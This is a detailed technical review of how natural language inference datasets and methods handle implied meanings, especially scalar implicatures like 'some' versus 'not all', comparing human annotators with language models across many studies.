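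*Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explicit from implied entailment. An explicit entailment follows directly from the words and grammar of the premise. An implied entailment needs a further step, such as logical reasoning, world knowledge or working out what a speaker means. In one premise, Diane asks whether Sophie would like to go to a party tonight, and Sophie replies that she is too tired.

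| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| Sophie claims to be too tired | explicit entailment |
| Sophie would prefer not to attend the party this evening | implied entailment |
| The party will take place outside | neutral |
| Sophie is excited to attend the party this evening | contradiction |

The INLI dataset has 10,000 premises with four hypotheses each. It was cheap to make because the researchers started from existing collections of indirect answers and social norms. Google's Gemini-Pro model turned each entry into a premise and an implied entailment, then wrote the other three hypotheses. The six researchers checked 200 pairs, with three people labeling each pair, and the majority label matched the intended one on 93.5%. They had discussed practice examples beforehand, so untrained readers might agree less often.

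Models trained on the older collections accepted far fewer implied entailments than explicit ones. After training on SNLI, T5-XXL, a 2019 language model, accepted 94% of the explicit entailments but only 50% of the implied ones. Havaldar and colleagues compare the 50% to random guessing, but the model could equally have learned a stricter standard from SNLI. Workers wrote "definitely true" captions for that collection, and the researchers estimate that only 9% of its entailments are implied.

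Training T5-XXL on INLI as well, with both kinds of entailment merged into one label, raised its accuracy on INLI from 78% to 91% and changed its scores on SNLI and MNLI by 1.3 points or less. A model can therefore become much more likely to accept implications while its scores on the usual tests barely change.

Larger models given only eight examples did worse than the trained ones. GPT-4 got 75% of all items right and 65% of the implied entailments. Claude 3 Sonnet did better on implied entailments (74%) than overall (69%), although the paper describes every model as weaker on them. These models are now at least two generations behind.

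The new "implied entailment" label still covers very different inferences. It applies to "The grocery store does not provide free bags" when a shopper in the story has to buy a bag, an inference that relies on knowledge of shops. It also applies to Sophie's reluctance, which is an implicature. A strictly logical conclusion that takes some working out would get the same label, so INLI doesn't record the distinction that Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen asked for.

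Contradiction also remains a single label, even when it depends on implicature. Sophie could be too tired and still excited about the party, so her reply conveys only by implicature that she isn't excited. Given "Some of the students passed", "Not all of the students passed" can now be labelled an implied entailment, but there is no "implied contradiction" label for "All of the students passed", so someone still has to choose between neutral and contradiction.

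### A probability instead of a label

In *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) asked online workers to rate on a slider how likely each hypothesis was, given its premise. They averaged two or three ratings for each of 61,597 SNLI pairs. The slider had finer steps near 0% and 100%, where people are most sensitive to small differences.

SNLI labels all of these hypotheses neutral for the premise "A man is singing into a microphone":

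| Hypothesis | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A man performs a song | 95% |
| A man is performing on stage | 84% |
| A man performing in a bar | 14% |
| A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium | 0.6% |

With such ratings, a researcher can choose the threshold for entailment after the ratings are collected and see how much the results depend on it. The ratings also expose some doubtful labels. In SNLI, the hypothesis that a celebrating wrestler is undefeated is labeled a contradiction of a premise in which one wrestler cries while the other celebrates, but the workers rated that hypothesis at 50%.

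By 2025, trained models were predicting these averages better than people did. The models in *Always Tell Me The Odds* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reached a rank correlation of about 0.81 with the original ratings, compared with 0.73 for the average of three new human ratings. Three people bring their own quirks to each item, while a model trained on 55,000 averages learns to predict the typical rating, so the higher correlation doesn't make the models more human than people.

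An average rating can also match no annotator's judgment. An average of 50% might come from two people who both think the hypothesis is as likely to be true as false, or from one who is sure it's true and one who is sure it's false. For "some" and "not all", a literal reader might put the slider near the middle, while a reader who takes "some" to imply "not all" might put it near the top. The average would fall between them.

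Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping all the ratings. They collected 25 to 30 ratings for each of 210 pairs, such as a drought in a region and the crops perishing. A statistical test found no significant sign of separate groups of readers on any pair, although with so few ratings it could easily miss a small group. When 30 new people rated 30 of the pairs, their averages correlated with the original ones at 0.98. For pairs about the consequences of events, about 30 people seem to be enough for a stable average, and the average represents their ratings fairly. Results may well differ for pairs built around "some" or "if".

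Kamath and colleagues also asked eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rate every pair 30 times. The models' ratings resembled people's on very likely and very unlikely hypotheses, but were rarely near the middle, where people's often were. They also almost never varied as much as people's. The scarcity of middle ratings is stronger evidence that the models differ from people than the smaller variation is. The variation is weak evidence because 30 answers from one model are more like 30 answers from one person than like answers from 30 people.

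### Several labels, each with a paraphrase

A sentence with two meanings needs two labels rather than an intermediate probability. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces AmbiEnt, a dataset built on this principle. It has 1,645 pairs, 35% of which have more than one label. Each of these labels comes with a rewritten sentence that allows only the corresponding reading.

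One hypothesis is "The cat was not hit by a car." Nine crowd workers labelled it against the original premise and then against the two rewrites:

| Premise | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car | 7 | 2 |
| I'm worried the cat was hit by a car | 9 | 0 |
| I'm sorry to share that the cat was hit by a car | 0 | 9 |

Across the ambiguous pairs, rewriting raised agreement from 0.12 to 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Liu and colleagues conclude that ambiguity explains much of the disagreement in NLI. Their result supports this for pairs that experts had already judged ambiguous. In the MNLI items that Jiang and de Marneffe examined, annotators disagreed most often about whether a likely conclusion was likely enough, and a paraphrase wouldn't settle that.

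This kind of annotation takes a lot of work. Liu and colleagues wrote or collected 142 pairs by hand and used a language model to generate the rest. They recruited 37 linguistics students to label 2,616 generated pairs and write the paraphrases, then reconciled the students' answers themselves and kept only 1,503 of those pairs.

The best results from 2023 were mostly poor:

| Task | Best model | For comparison |
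|---|---|---|
| Write a correct paraphrase and label for each reading | GPT-4, 32% | AmbiEnt's own paraphrases, 90% |
| Judge statements about what a sentence can mean | GPT-4, 63% | guessing, 50% |
| Find the true readings' continuations less surprising than an altered sentence's | FLAN-T5, 81% | guessing, 33% |
| Predict the exact set of labels | a trained RoBERTa, 44% | guessing, 14% |

The second task used four true-or-false statements about each paraphrase: that the sentence may mean it, doesn't necessarily mean it, cannot mean it, and can only mean it. GPT-4 judged all four correctly for 2.5% of paraphrases, below the 6.25% expected from random answers. For 76% of the pairs of readings, it accepted both that the sentence could only mean the first and that it could only mean the second. Those answers are incoherent, but a strong preference for answering "true" would also produce them.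 A model that always answered "true" would score 50% on the individual statements and never get all four right.

*Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on 62 ambiguous AmbiEnt pairs and their unambiguous versions. When simply told to answer "Ambiguous" where appropriate, neither model detected any of the ambiguous pairs. A prompt that told them to stop and consider whether they had enough context raised GPT-4o's detection rate to 21% and Llama's to 2%. The models labelled between 68% and 74% of the unambiguous versions correctly.

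The simple instruction had a very different effect on GPT-4o when the ambiguity was in a pronoun, as in "Ruth told the aunt that she baffled the granddaughter." GPT-4o detected 83% of the ambiguous pronouns but resolved only 42% of the clear ones correctly. People, who could also answer "probably", detected 78% and resolved 77%. So a low detection rate on AmbiEnt doesn't show that a model never detects ambiguity, and a high one may mean that it also reports ambiguity in clear sentences.

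These models are also old, and the closest result for a newer model comes from outside NLI. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) tests GPT-5.4 on ambiguous database questions and concludes that specific training helps more than a bigger model or longer thinking.

A set of labels could include both answer keys for "some", one for "some and possibly all" and one for "some but not all", but it wouldn't show how often people choose each reading. In the cat example, neutral and contradiction count equally, though seven of the nine workers initially chose neutral. A model that always picked the rarer reading would therefore score as well as one that always picked the more common reading.

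Paraphrases can also introduce new inferences. For the premise "John and Anna are married" and the hypothesis that they are not a couple, five workers chose neutral and four chose contradiction. One rewrite removes an ambiguity by saying that they "are both married", but it also adds an implicature. Two workers then chose entailment, probably because they reasoned that nobody would describe a husband and wife that way.

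### Scoring against the shares of readers

A researcher can also do without a correct label and compare two sets of shares: p, the shares of people who choose each label, and q, the shares the model gives to the same labels. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart they are. It uses their average, m = (p + q)/2, and the entropy H from the ChaosNLI calculations:

JSD(p, q) = H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

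With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 bits when the model and people choose each label in the same proportions, and 1 bit when they never choose the same label.

Suppose 70% of people say entailment and 30% neutral, which gives H(p) = 0.88 bits. A model that always answers entailment has H(q) = 0. The averaged shares are 85% and 15%, so H(m) = 0.61 bits and

JSD = 0.61 − 0.44 − 0 = 0.17 bits

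The table compares this with other models, and with their expected agreement with a random person:

| Model's answers | Divergence from people | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 70% entailment, 30% neutral | 0 | 0.58 |
| always entailment | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| always neutral | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| always contradiction | 1 | 0 |

Expected agreement is again highest for the model that always gives the majority answer, but divergence is lowest for the model that matches the shares of human answers. Divergence can test whether a model could stand in for a crowd, but it is a strange test of whether a model reads like a person, because a person who consistently gives one of the two human answers also diverges from the crowd by 0.17 or 0.49 bits.

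The abbreviation JSD can also mislead, because some papers, including one by Riedler and colleagues, use it for the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is normally the square root of the divergence. On that measure, the model that always answers entailment would score 0.41 instead of 0.17.

More annotators do help here, because the shares have to be accurate. The standard error of a 70% share is √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), where n is the number of people. That is about 20 percentage points for five people and under 5 for a hundred. The SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI alone took more than 300,000 judgements.

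Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, used those judgements to ask whether NLI tests are still useful for large language models. They tested six models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families on five benchmarks: SNLI, MNLI, two sets designed to defeat earlier models, and one on choosing the likelier explanation of two events. All six were base models, which haven't had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The models did badly on most of the tests when given no examples, and much better when given even one. The best scored 80% to 90% on some benchmarks but stayed below 70% on the hardest, Adversarial NLI.

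The researchers then read 40 MNLI items that the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, got wrong, and all of them left at least some room for interpretation. One premise says that "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The model chose neutral, as did 31 of 100 people. The other 69 chose contradiction, the label in the answer key.

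Models also sometimes got credit for an answer that fewer people chose. For the premise "Sorry but that's how it is" and the hypothesis that there are no apologies about it, the model got credit for contradiction, but more people chose entailment (48 against 40). When Madaan and colleagues replaced MNLI's labels with the majority labels from ChaosNLI, Llama 3.1 70B gained 10 points on those items and Mixtral 8x7B lost 2.5.

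To compare shares, the researchers used the probabilities each model gave to the answer letters. Every model was closer to people than chance was, and larger models were closer than smaller ones, but all of them were much further from people than two groups of people are from each other. (The abstract describes this result as higher "similarity" to people, but the results section shows that it means divergence.) The divergence also fell steadily as the researchers trained two models from scratch. However, these probabilities needn't represent different readers, because a model that gives entailment 70% may just be unsure of its answer.

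Panels of models don't reproduce the spread of human answers either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compares the votes of nine models with the human labels on 1,000 ChaosNLI items. To match the human shares, an average of 19% of the panel's votes would have had to change on the third of items where people agreed most, and 35% on the third where they agreed least. Some of the mismatch comes from having only nine votes. On an item that splits people evenly between two labels, nine randomly chosen people would be off by about 14% on average. The rest fits the paper's explanation that the models tend to make the same choice and so don't behave like nine independent readers.

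In November 2026, Riedler and colleagues reported similar limits for 13 models that can read both text and images. The best model matched the majority label for more than 90% of the caption pairs, but most of those labels were neutral, which makes a high score easier to reach. When photographs replaced the captions, the models' accuracy fell, and the probabilities they gave each label were further from the share of people who chose it. With both captions and photographs, the models' uncertainty was only weakly related to people's.

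Training can bring the share a model gives each answer closer to the share of people who choose it. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity without changing its weights. Across 14 benchmarks of human judgement, this reduced the average divergence for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.565 to 0.352. Adjusting only the model's output probabilities reduced it almost as much, to 0.377. The benchmarks include ratings of how natural a chat reply sounds, so the average is little evidence about entailment. A model could also learn how often people disagree without learning what they disagree about.

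### One split, several causes

The main objection to scoring against vote shares is that a split needn't come from different readings, as the Sir James item showed. People divided over the cat because "I'm afraid" has two meanings, but they probably divided over Sir James because their thresholds differed. Sometimes people misread the sentences. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) reprints a ChaosNLI item whose premise says that economists grew tired of clever analyses and turned toward data collection. The hypothesis says that they tired of "data collection and clever analyses". Entailment got 45% of the votes, neutral 17% and contradiction 38%.

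That premise can hardly be read as saying that the economists were tired of data collection. Most of the 45% probably recognised the wording and missed the addition. To get a perfect divergence score, a model would have to make the same mistake 45% of the time. In the cat example, by contrast, a good reader would ask which meaning the speaker intended, and in the Sir James example, they would answer "probably". The share of annotators who chose each label doesn't show which response is appropriate, and collecting more labels would only measure those shares more precisely.

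Collecting explanations along with labels partly solves the problem. A second round of judgements, like the one in *VariErr NLI*, would give researchers a reason to discard the label that came from misreading the economists example but keep the labels from both readings of the cat example. Even without explanations, researchers can detect differences in annotators' thresholds if the same people label many items. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* finds lasting differences in how strictly annotators judge each other's labels, and attributes much of the disagreement in its case study to such stable tendencies.

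Explanations also need interpreting, and people don't always interpret them the same way. Riedler and colleagues had two people independently decide whether annotators' labels and reasons had changed between caption and photograph, and the two agreed on 89% of 101 cases. Hong and colleagues sorted explanations into eight kinds. In their two datasets, agreement was 90% and 88% for explanations based on the premise not mentioning something, but 76% and 78% for those based on what a speaker would normally mean.

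Explanations of the first kind were also by far the most common, and they leave open the most important question, which is whether the annotator noticed the implicature. Someone who labels "Not all of the students passed" neutral because the premise doesn't say so may have taken "some" to include "all", or may have understood "some" to imply "not all" but decided that implicatures don't count.

*EVADE* (2025) uses a language model to write and check explanations, which would be much cheaper than paying people to do it. It cites earlier work in which explanations written by models predicted the share of people choosing each label about as well as explanations written by people. But a model justifying a label someone else chose can only give a plausible reason, which may not be that person's reason.

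Asking people which paraphrase they had in mind would be more direct. Someone who picks "some but not all" and still answers neutral is applying a strict standard, while someone who picks "some and possibly all" is reading literally. Liu and colleagues came close to this with AmbiEnt, but they asked workers which paraphrases were possible, not which one they had used to choose their first label.

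## Can interpretation be tested without entailment labels?

Labeling the logical relation between two sentences requires deciding both what they convey and what counts as entailment. Several methods remove the second decision. Some record the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, whether it drops an inference when the speaker retracts it, or which paraphrase it selects. Others start from equations that describe how listeners or speakers behave.

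| Method | What the researcher records | How a literal reader of "some" would stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Probability comparison | which continuation is likelier | different continuations, if the researcher picks suitable ones |
| Withdrawal | belief in "not all" before and after "in fact, all" | unsure about "not all" at the start |
| Choice of meaning | which paraphrase the reader picks | picks the literal paraphrase |
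| Listener equations | how answers shift with the situation | no shift beyond the literal meaning |
| Text probabilities | how often one sentence follows another | not at all, because the test aims at literal entailment |

### Which continuation is likelier?

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers with access to these numbers can use them directly instead of asking the model about a sentence. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two approaches. Their example of the direct method has three steps:

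1. Give the model the opening "The keys to the cabinet".
2. Read off the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word.
3. Count the answer as correct if "are" is likelier.

The prompted version puts the same opening inside a question about which word is most likely to come next. A model that handled such questions perfectly would give the same probabilities in both versions. But a model can learn which verb fits and still be bad at answering questions about sentences.

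Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models and three from the GPT-3 family on word prediction, plausibility ("The archer released the arrow" versus "The archer released the interview") and grammar. The direct method gave the best results, with a few exceptions. The two methods agreed less as the question became less like next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge tested.

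That conclusion seems right, but each of their items had one clearly better option, and none tested implicature. With "some", both readings are possible, and a sentence's probability reflects what people tend to write rather than what they conclude. "Some of the students passed, but not all" may be likelier than "Some of the students passed, in fact all of them" because its wording is more common. People may even add "but not all" because they doubt that "some" alone conveys it.

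A better comparison would keep the continuation the same and change the opening. Let c be "The rest will retake the exam", and let

D = log P(c | "Some of the students passed.") − log P(c | "At least some of the students passed.")

The two openings have the same literal meaning, so D should be near zero for a literal reader. An enriching reader should find c more likely after plain "some", which would make D positive. But "at least some" also suggests that the speaker isn't sure, so even this comparison would need a human standard. Researchers could set one by asking people to continue both openings and counting how often they mention students who failed.

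The method is harder to use on models that reason before they answer. If r is a piece of written-out reasoning, the probability of an answer is

P(answer | question) = Σ P(r | question) × P(answer | question, r)

where the sum covers every reasoning text the model could produce. Nobody can compute that sum, so researchers have to estimate it by running the model many times. Reading the probabilities before any reasoning is easy, but it leaves out the step that made most of Kou and colleagues' models more literal about "some".

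Many companies also hide the probabilities. OpenAI, for example, stopped letting users look up the probability of any token they chose for one of its GPT-3.5 models. Researchers can instead ask a closed model the same question repeatedly and count the answers, but ten answers give a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. This approach also loses the direct method's main advantage of not needing a question, as did Rakshit and colleagues' comparison of "yes" and "no" in Llama 2.

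### Does the model take the inference back?

Speakers can withdraw an implicature, so a researcher can test whether a model's interpretation changes when they do. The researcher can measure how strongly the model favors the reading "not all of the students passed" after "Some of the students passed", then add "in fact, all of them did" and measure again.

| Reader | Belief in "not all" after "some" | After "in fact, all" |
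|---|---|---|
| Literal | unsure | rejects it |
| Enriching | accepts it | rejects it |
| Fixed rule that "some" means "not all" | accepts it | still accepts it |

Both measurements are necessary. A literal reader's belief in "not all" also falls when the speaker says "all", so a fall alone doesn't show that the reader ever drew the implicature.

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind with 271 items. In 46 of them, someone uses "some" in a recorded telephone conversation. For example, one speaker complains that some places "really nail them for tax", which implies that not all places do. The researchers then added "i think they all do that now" to withdraw the implicature. Another 50 items contain other implicatures from telephone conversations, with withdrawals taken from the same conversations.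 The rest come from newspaper articles and short invented exchanges.

Models classified each interpretation as true or false. A model passed the first part of an item if it gave "true" a higher probability than "false", and the second part if the probability of "true" fell after the withdrawal. Ninety people rated the same interpretations from 1 (impossible) to 7 (certain), with five people per item. Nobody saw an item both with and without its withdrawal.

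| Reader | "Some": infers "not all" | "Some": belief falls | "Some": both | Other telephone items: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| Qwen 3 32B, thinking | 93% | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 83% | 93% | 80% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 76% | 72% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 57% | 57% | 54% |
| Qwen 3 4B, no thinking | 100% | 30% | 30% | 48% |

Qwen 3 4B looks most like the fixed rule. It accepted "not all" in all 46 items, so a test that stopped after the first part would have given it a perfect score. But when the speaker went on to suggest "all", its confidence fell in only 14 of them.

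A model can also easily pass the first part for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B accepted the "not all" interpretation of all 46 items even when the researchers removed the speaker's words. An interpretation such as "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax" is plausible even without those words. Of the models in the table, Gemma 3 4B has the best combined score on the other telephone items, but it accepted 92% of those interpretations without seeing the conversation and 70% after seeing it. Its score probably partly reflects a tendency to answer "true".

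The requirement for the second part is very weak. Any fall counts, even from 95% to 94%, so a model whose probabilities moved at random would pass about half the time. Requiring the probability to fall from above 50% to below it would be more convincing.

The test was harder for GPT-5.4 than for the open models because its probabilities came from ten sampled answers. A small loss of confidence would not show up if it answered "true" all ten times both before and after the withdrawal, and its score could not fall if it never answered "true" to begin with. On the other telephone items, its belief fell only 36% of the time, compared with 84% for Qwen 3 32B, and some of that gap may come from the sampling.

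Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues conclude that models are better at keeping beliefs than changing them. With thinking turned off, GPT-5.4 kept its answer after 96% of irrelevant remarks in the telephone items, but made the right change after about a third of the remarks that supported or withdrew the belief. These figures aren't comparable, because the model only had to stay on the same side of 50% to keep a belief, whereas it had to move in a particular direction to change one, and a belief already at ten out of ten can't rise.

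The researchers scored people by yet another criterion. They rescaled each person's ratings around that person's average, and counted an implicature as recognised if its mean rescaled rating was above zero. Half of the test items each person saw included a withdrawal, which lowered that average. An implicature could therefore count as recognised with a rating near the middle of the scale, so the 100% for "some" doesn't mean that every participant inferred "not all".

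When a speaker adds "in fact, all", belief in "not all" should fall, and no survey is needed to establish that. Other withdrawn inferences do require a survey of people's judgements. For example, one speaker says they live close to a golf course, which suggests that the family plays there, and then adds that the house is taking up time. How much this should weaken the inference is a matter of judgement. People's judgements are also the only standard for how strongly a reader should believe "not all" before the speaker adds "in fact, all".

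### Choosing among paraphrases

A wrong label doesn't show how a reader misunderstood a sentence. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, used short stories with several possible interpretations, each representing a different way of reading. In one, Nate is on his way out when his wife gestures towards an overflowing garbage bag and asks whether he is going out. The options are:

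- she wants Nate to take the garbage out (intended);
- she wants to know Nate's plans (literal);
- she wants Nate to bring his friends over (distractor);
- she wants Nate to spend more time with the family (distractor).

A model that picks the second option has understood the words but missed the request. One that picks the third or fourth has probably just associated "going out" with friends or family. The two best models of 2022, Flan-T5 XL and a version of GPT-3, scored high. When they were wrong, they usually chose the literal option, as people did. The models had more trouble with humour, irony and evasive replies.

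The error analysis is reliable only if each answer option matches the interpretation it is meant to represent. In another story, Bob says of an investment company, "The investors are squirrels collecting nuts." The option marked as literal is that the company hired squirrels, but Bob's sentence doesn't literally mean that, so someone who took it literally would have no suitable answer. Hu and colleagues point out that their "correct" answers are a norm and that people vary widely in how they use non-literal language.

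The same format would suit "some". After a teacher says "Some of the students passed", the options could be that the teacher thinks some failed, doesn't know whether any failed, or is leaving open whether any failed. Unlike an NLI label, this would separate the full implicature from the weaker conclusion a listener should draw when the teacher hasn't marked all the papers.

An older benchmark gives some evidence that choosing a label is difficult in itself. In *PUB*, Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues (2024) had models sort indirect answers into five categories, such as "yes", "no" and "yes, subject to conditions". In a second version, the prompt also stated what the answer implied. Most of the models improved only slightly, and so did people. If missing the implied meaning had been the main problem, supplying it should have helped much more, so some of the errors probably came from choosing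 the category.

Kang (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, gave people and four models the same 36 items, each with two interpretations. The correct interpretation was implied in 21 items and literal in 15. Two models chose an interpretation in reply to a prompt, as people did. For the other two, Kang compared the surprisal (negative log probability) of the two interpretations and counted the one with lower surprisal as the model's choice.

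| Reader | Measure | All items | Implied | Literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | choice | 91% | 90% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | choice | 86% | 81% | 93% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | choice | 81% | 67% | 100% |
| RoBERTa-large | surprisal | 56% | 62% | 47% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | surprisal | 44% | 43% | 47% |

(Kang reports 92.1% for people, which appears to include three attention checks that all 20 remaining participants had passed.)

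Kang concludes that surprisal fails to capture human-like interpretation. This seems to contradict Hu and Levy, but Kang never used both surprisal and prompting on the same model. Kang measured surprisal on GPT-Neo and RoBERTa, which are much older and less capable than the two models that answered prompts. The prompts also gave those two models a considerable hint by explaining the difference between implied and literal meaning. The low surprisal scores could therefore come from either the measure or the models. Hu and Levy applied both measures to each of their models, so their result is better evidence about the measures, though not about implicature.

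The items with "some" and "all" show why the literal condition matters. GPT-Neo and RoBERTa each got all three implied items right when the speaker said "some", but only one of three items right when the speaker said "all". They may have tended to pick one kind of interpretation whatever the speaker said, so their success on the implied items is weak evidence that they read "some" as people do.

The two choices also leave out some reasonable answers. For "Carolyn had the ability to paint the board", the implied option is that she could have painted it but didn't, and the "literal" option is that she could and did. Taken literally, the sentence leaves open whether she painted it. Kang acknowledges that some readers may prefer this third interpretation. GPT-4o mini and Gemini did worst on sentences like this, but a careful literal reader would also have had to guess.

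### An equation for the listener

The rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns Grice's reasoning into probabilities. It has three parts. Here u is what the speaker says, w is a possible situation, P(w) is how likely that situation seemed beforehand, and "∝" means that the values must then be scaled to add up to 1:

- literal listener: L₀(w | u) ∝ P(w) if u is true in w, and 0 otherwise;
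- speaker: S(u | w) ∝ exp(α[log L₀(w | u) − cost(u)]);
- pragmatic listener: L₁(w | u) ∝ P(w) × S(u | w).

The literal listener only rules out situations in which the sentence is false. The speaker prefers sentences that would lead this listener to the true situation, as long as they aren't too long or difficult. The number α sets how strong that preference is. The pragmatic listener infers the situation by considering what such a speaker would have said in each one.

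Suppose it is equally likely that all of the students passed or that only some did. The teacher can say "some" or "all", with no penalty for either word, and α is 1.

1. After "some", the literal listener gives each situation 50%. After "all", the literal listener is certain that all passed.
2. If only some passed, the teacher has to say "some". If all passed, "some" has a weight of 0.5 and "all" a weight of 1, so the teacher says "some" a third of the time.
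3. After "some", the pragmatic listener compares 0.5 × 1 with 0.5 × ⅓, and so believes "not all" with a probability of 75%.

Changing the assumptions changes the result:

| Assumptions | "Not all", literal listener | "Not all", pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 50% | 75% |
| α is 4 | 50% | 94% |
| 90% chance beforehand that all passed | 10% | 19% |
| Teacher hasn't seen all the papers | 50% | 50% |
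| Teacher could also say "some but not all" | 50% | 50% |
| The same, but the longer phrase has a cost of log 4 | 50% | 67% |

In the fourth row, the teacher can't honestly say "all", so "some" gives no information about the unmarked papers. A researcher can give a language model each of these situations and see whether its answers change in the same way. A model that always infers "not all" would give the same answer throughout, while the answers of a model that reads "some" literally would stay close to those in the middle column.

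The equations can't replace human data, though. The predicted belief is 75% when α is 1 and 94% when α is 4, and the theory doesn't determine which value of α is right, so researchers normally choose the one that best fits people's answers. They may also have to ask people beforehand how likely each situation seems.

The prediction also depends on which alternatives the researcher lists, as the last two rows show. If the teacher could have said "some but not all" just as easily, choosing plain "some" is no longer evidence against "all", and the implicature disappears. It returns when the longer phrase takes more effort to say. For most sentences outside the laboratory, nobody has such a list of alternatives.

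Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, use language models to generate the alternatives. Their three systems don't use the equations above, but they depend on alternatives in the same way. One has to describe a target so that a listener can tell it apart from other things:

1. A language model proposes several descriptions of the target.
2. A language model judges whether each description is true of the target and of everything else in view.
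3. An ordinary program calculates what share of the other things each description rules out.
4. If no description rules out all of them, the language model adds detail to the best ones, for up to five rounds.

The other two systems interpret what a speaker says. One deals with unusual wordings that suggest an unusual situation, and the other looks for meanings that would explain why a speaker seems to break one of Grice's conversational rules.

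The systems were accurate and often did better than simpler ones. Tsvilodub and colleagues also checked each part separately. The language models were good at proposing alternatives, but they were better at intuitive assessments than at the formal ones that theories of meaning require. So a system can reach the right interpretation even though one of its steps works poorly, which is the same problem as a correct label with a faulty explanation. Using such a system as the standard for testing another language model would also be risky, because the standard would reflect the first model's tendencies.

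### Entailment from the probabilities of texts

If people choose their words for a reason, ordinary text should contain evidence of which sentences entail which. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved that it does, under certain assumptions about speakers.

The simplest version imagines speakers who pick each sentence at random from those they believe. Suppose that John has either two cats or one, with equal chances. Someone who believes he has two can say "John has two cats" or "John has a cat". Someone who believes he has one can say "John has a cat" or "John has only one cat". Then:

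- "two cats" followed by "a cat" has a probability of ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛, and so does "two cats" said twice;
- "a cat" followed by "two cats" also has a probability of ⅛, but "a cat" said twice has a probability of ¼, because speakers of both kinds can say it.

After "two cats", a speaker is as likely to say "a cat" as to repeat "two cats", because "a cat" is true in every situation where "two cats" is. After "a cat", a speaker is less likely to say "two cats" than to repeat "a cat", because in one of the situations John has only one cat. In general, x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx), where xy is x followed by y.

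Real people don't choose true sentences at random. The main proof therefore uses speakers who weigh how informative a sentence is against its cost, in a more general form of the speaker equation above. If $ marks the end of a text, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The left side compares adding y after x with stopping after x. If x entails y, adding y tells the listener nothing new, so only the effort of saying y affects the comparison. Repeating y after y is also uninformative, so the right side measures the same effort. If y adds information to x, speakers have more reason to say it, so the left side should be larger than the right.

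Merrill and colleagues later described an exception in an erratum. The equation can also hold for some rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other. A sentence that would be very informative after x, but is hardly ever true after it, can appear as rarely as a redundant one.

Using the equation by counting sentences would take far too much text. The 2022 paper estimates that four-word sentences would require about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly the amount used for GPT-3, and ten-word sentences about 10¹⁷. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but training does little to make its estimate of p(yy) accurate, because people seldom say the same thing twice in a row. In an artificial language with three situations and seven expressions, a simple model's probabilities partly separated entailed pairs from others.

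The proof also depends on speakers who never gain anything by being redundant. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real sentences, with probabilities from models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2. They scored each pair by the difference between the logarithms of the two sides:

score = log [p(xy) / p(x$)] − log [p(yy) / p(y$)]

Entailed pairs should score near zero and other pairs higher. But on four general NLI collections, including RTE and MNLI, entailed pairs tended to score higher than the others. The reversed test separated the pairs better than chance, though far from perfectly, and generally worked better with models that were better at predicting text. The original test worked for pairs that tested "and" and "or", but not for those that tested "all" and "some".

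One likely reason is that people are redundant much more often than the proof allows. The researchers looked for sentences that followed logically from the five before them. These made up between 0.24% of sentences in Wikipedia and 1.88% in a collection of news articles. By a rough calculation, the figure would be below 0.005% if speakers avoided redundancy. About 44% of the redundant sentences repeated something, often for emphasis. One reviewer complains about a lemon in a beer and then adds, "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions, such as a remark at the end of a restaurant review that the oysters were disappointing.

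Repetition alone doesn't seem to explain the reversal. Speakers might repeat themselves in case the listener missed something, so the researchers changed the test to allow for this, and it still worked only in reverse. They think explanations might account for the reversal better. After someone describes oysters as watery and tasteless, the conclusion is easy to follow, so it may be worth stating even though it adds no information. This account is incomplete because it doesn't predict that "and" and "or" behave differently. Errors in the models' probabilities could also have caused the reversal.

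Even a working version of the test might not separate literal from enriched readings. In the proof, a sentence is redundant only if the earlier one literally guarantees it, so "not all" is new information after "some". But a real listener who takes "some" to mean "some but not all" learns little from hearing "Not all of the students passed" next. If writers allow for such listeners, an implicature could look like an entailment in their texts.

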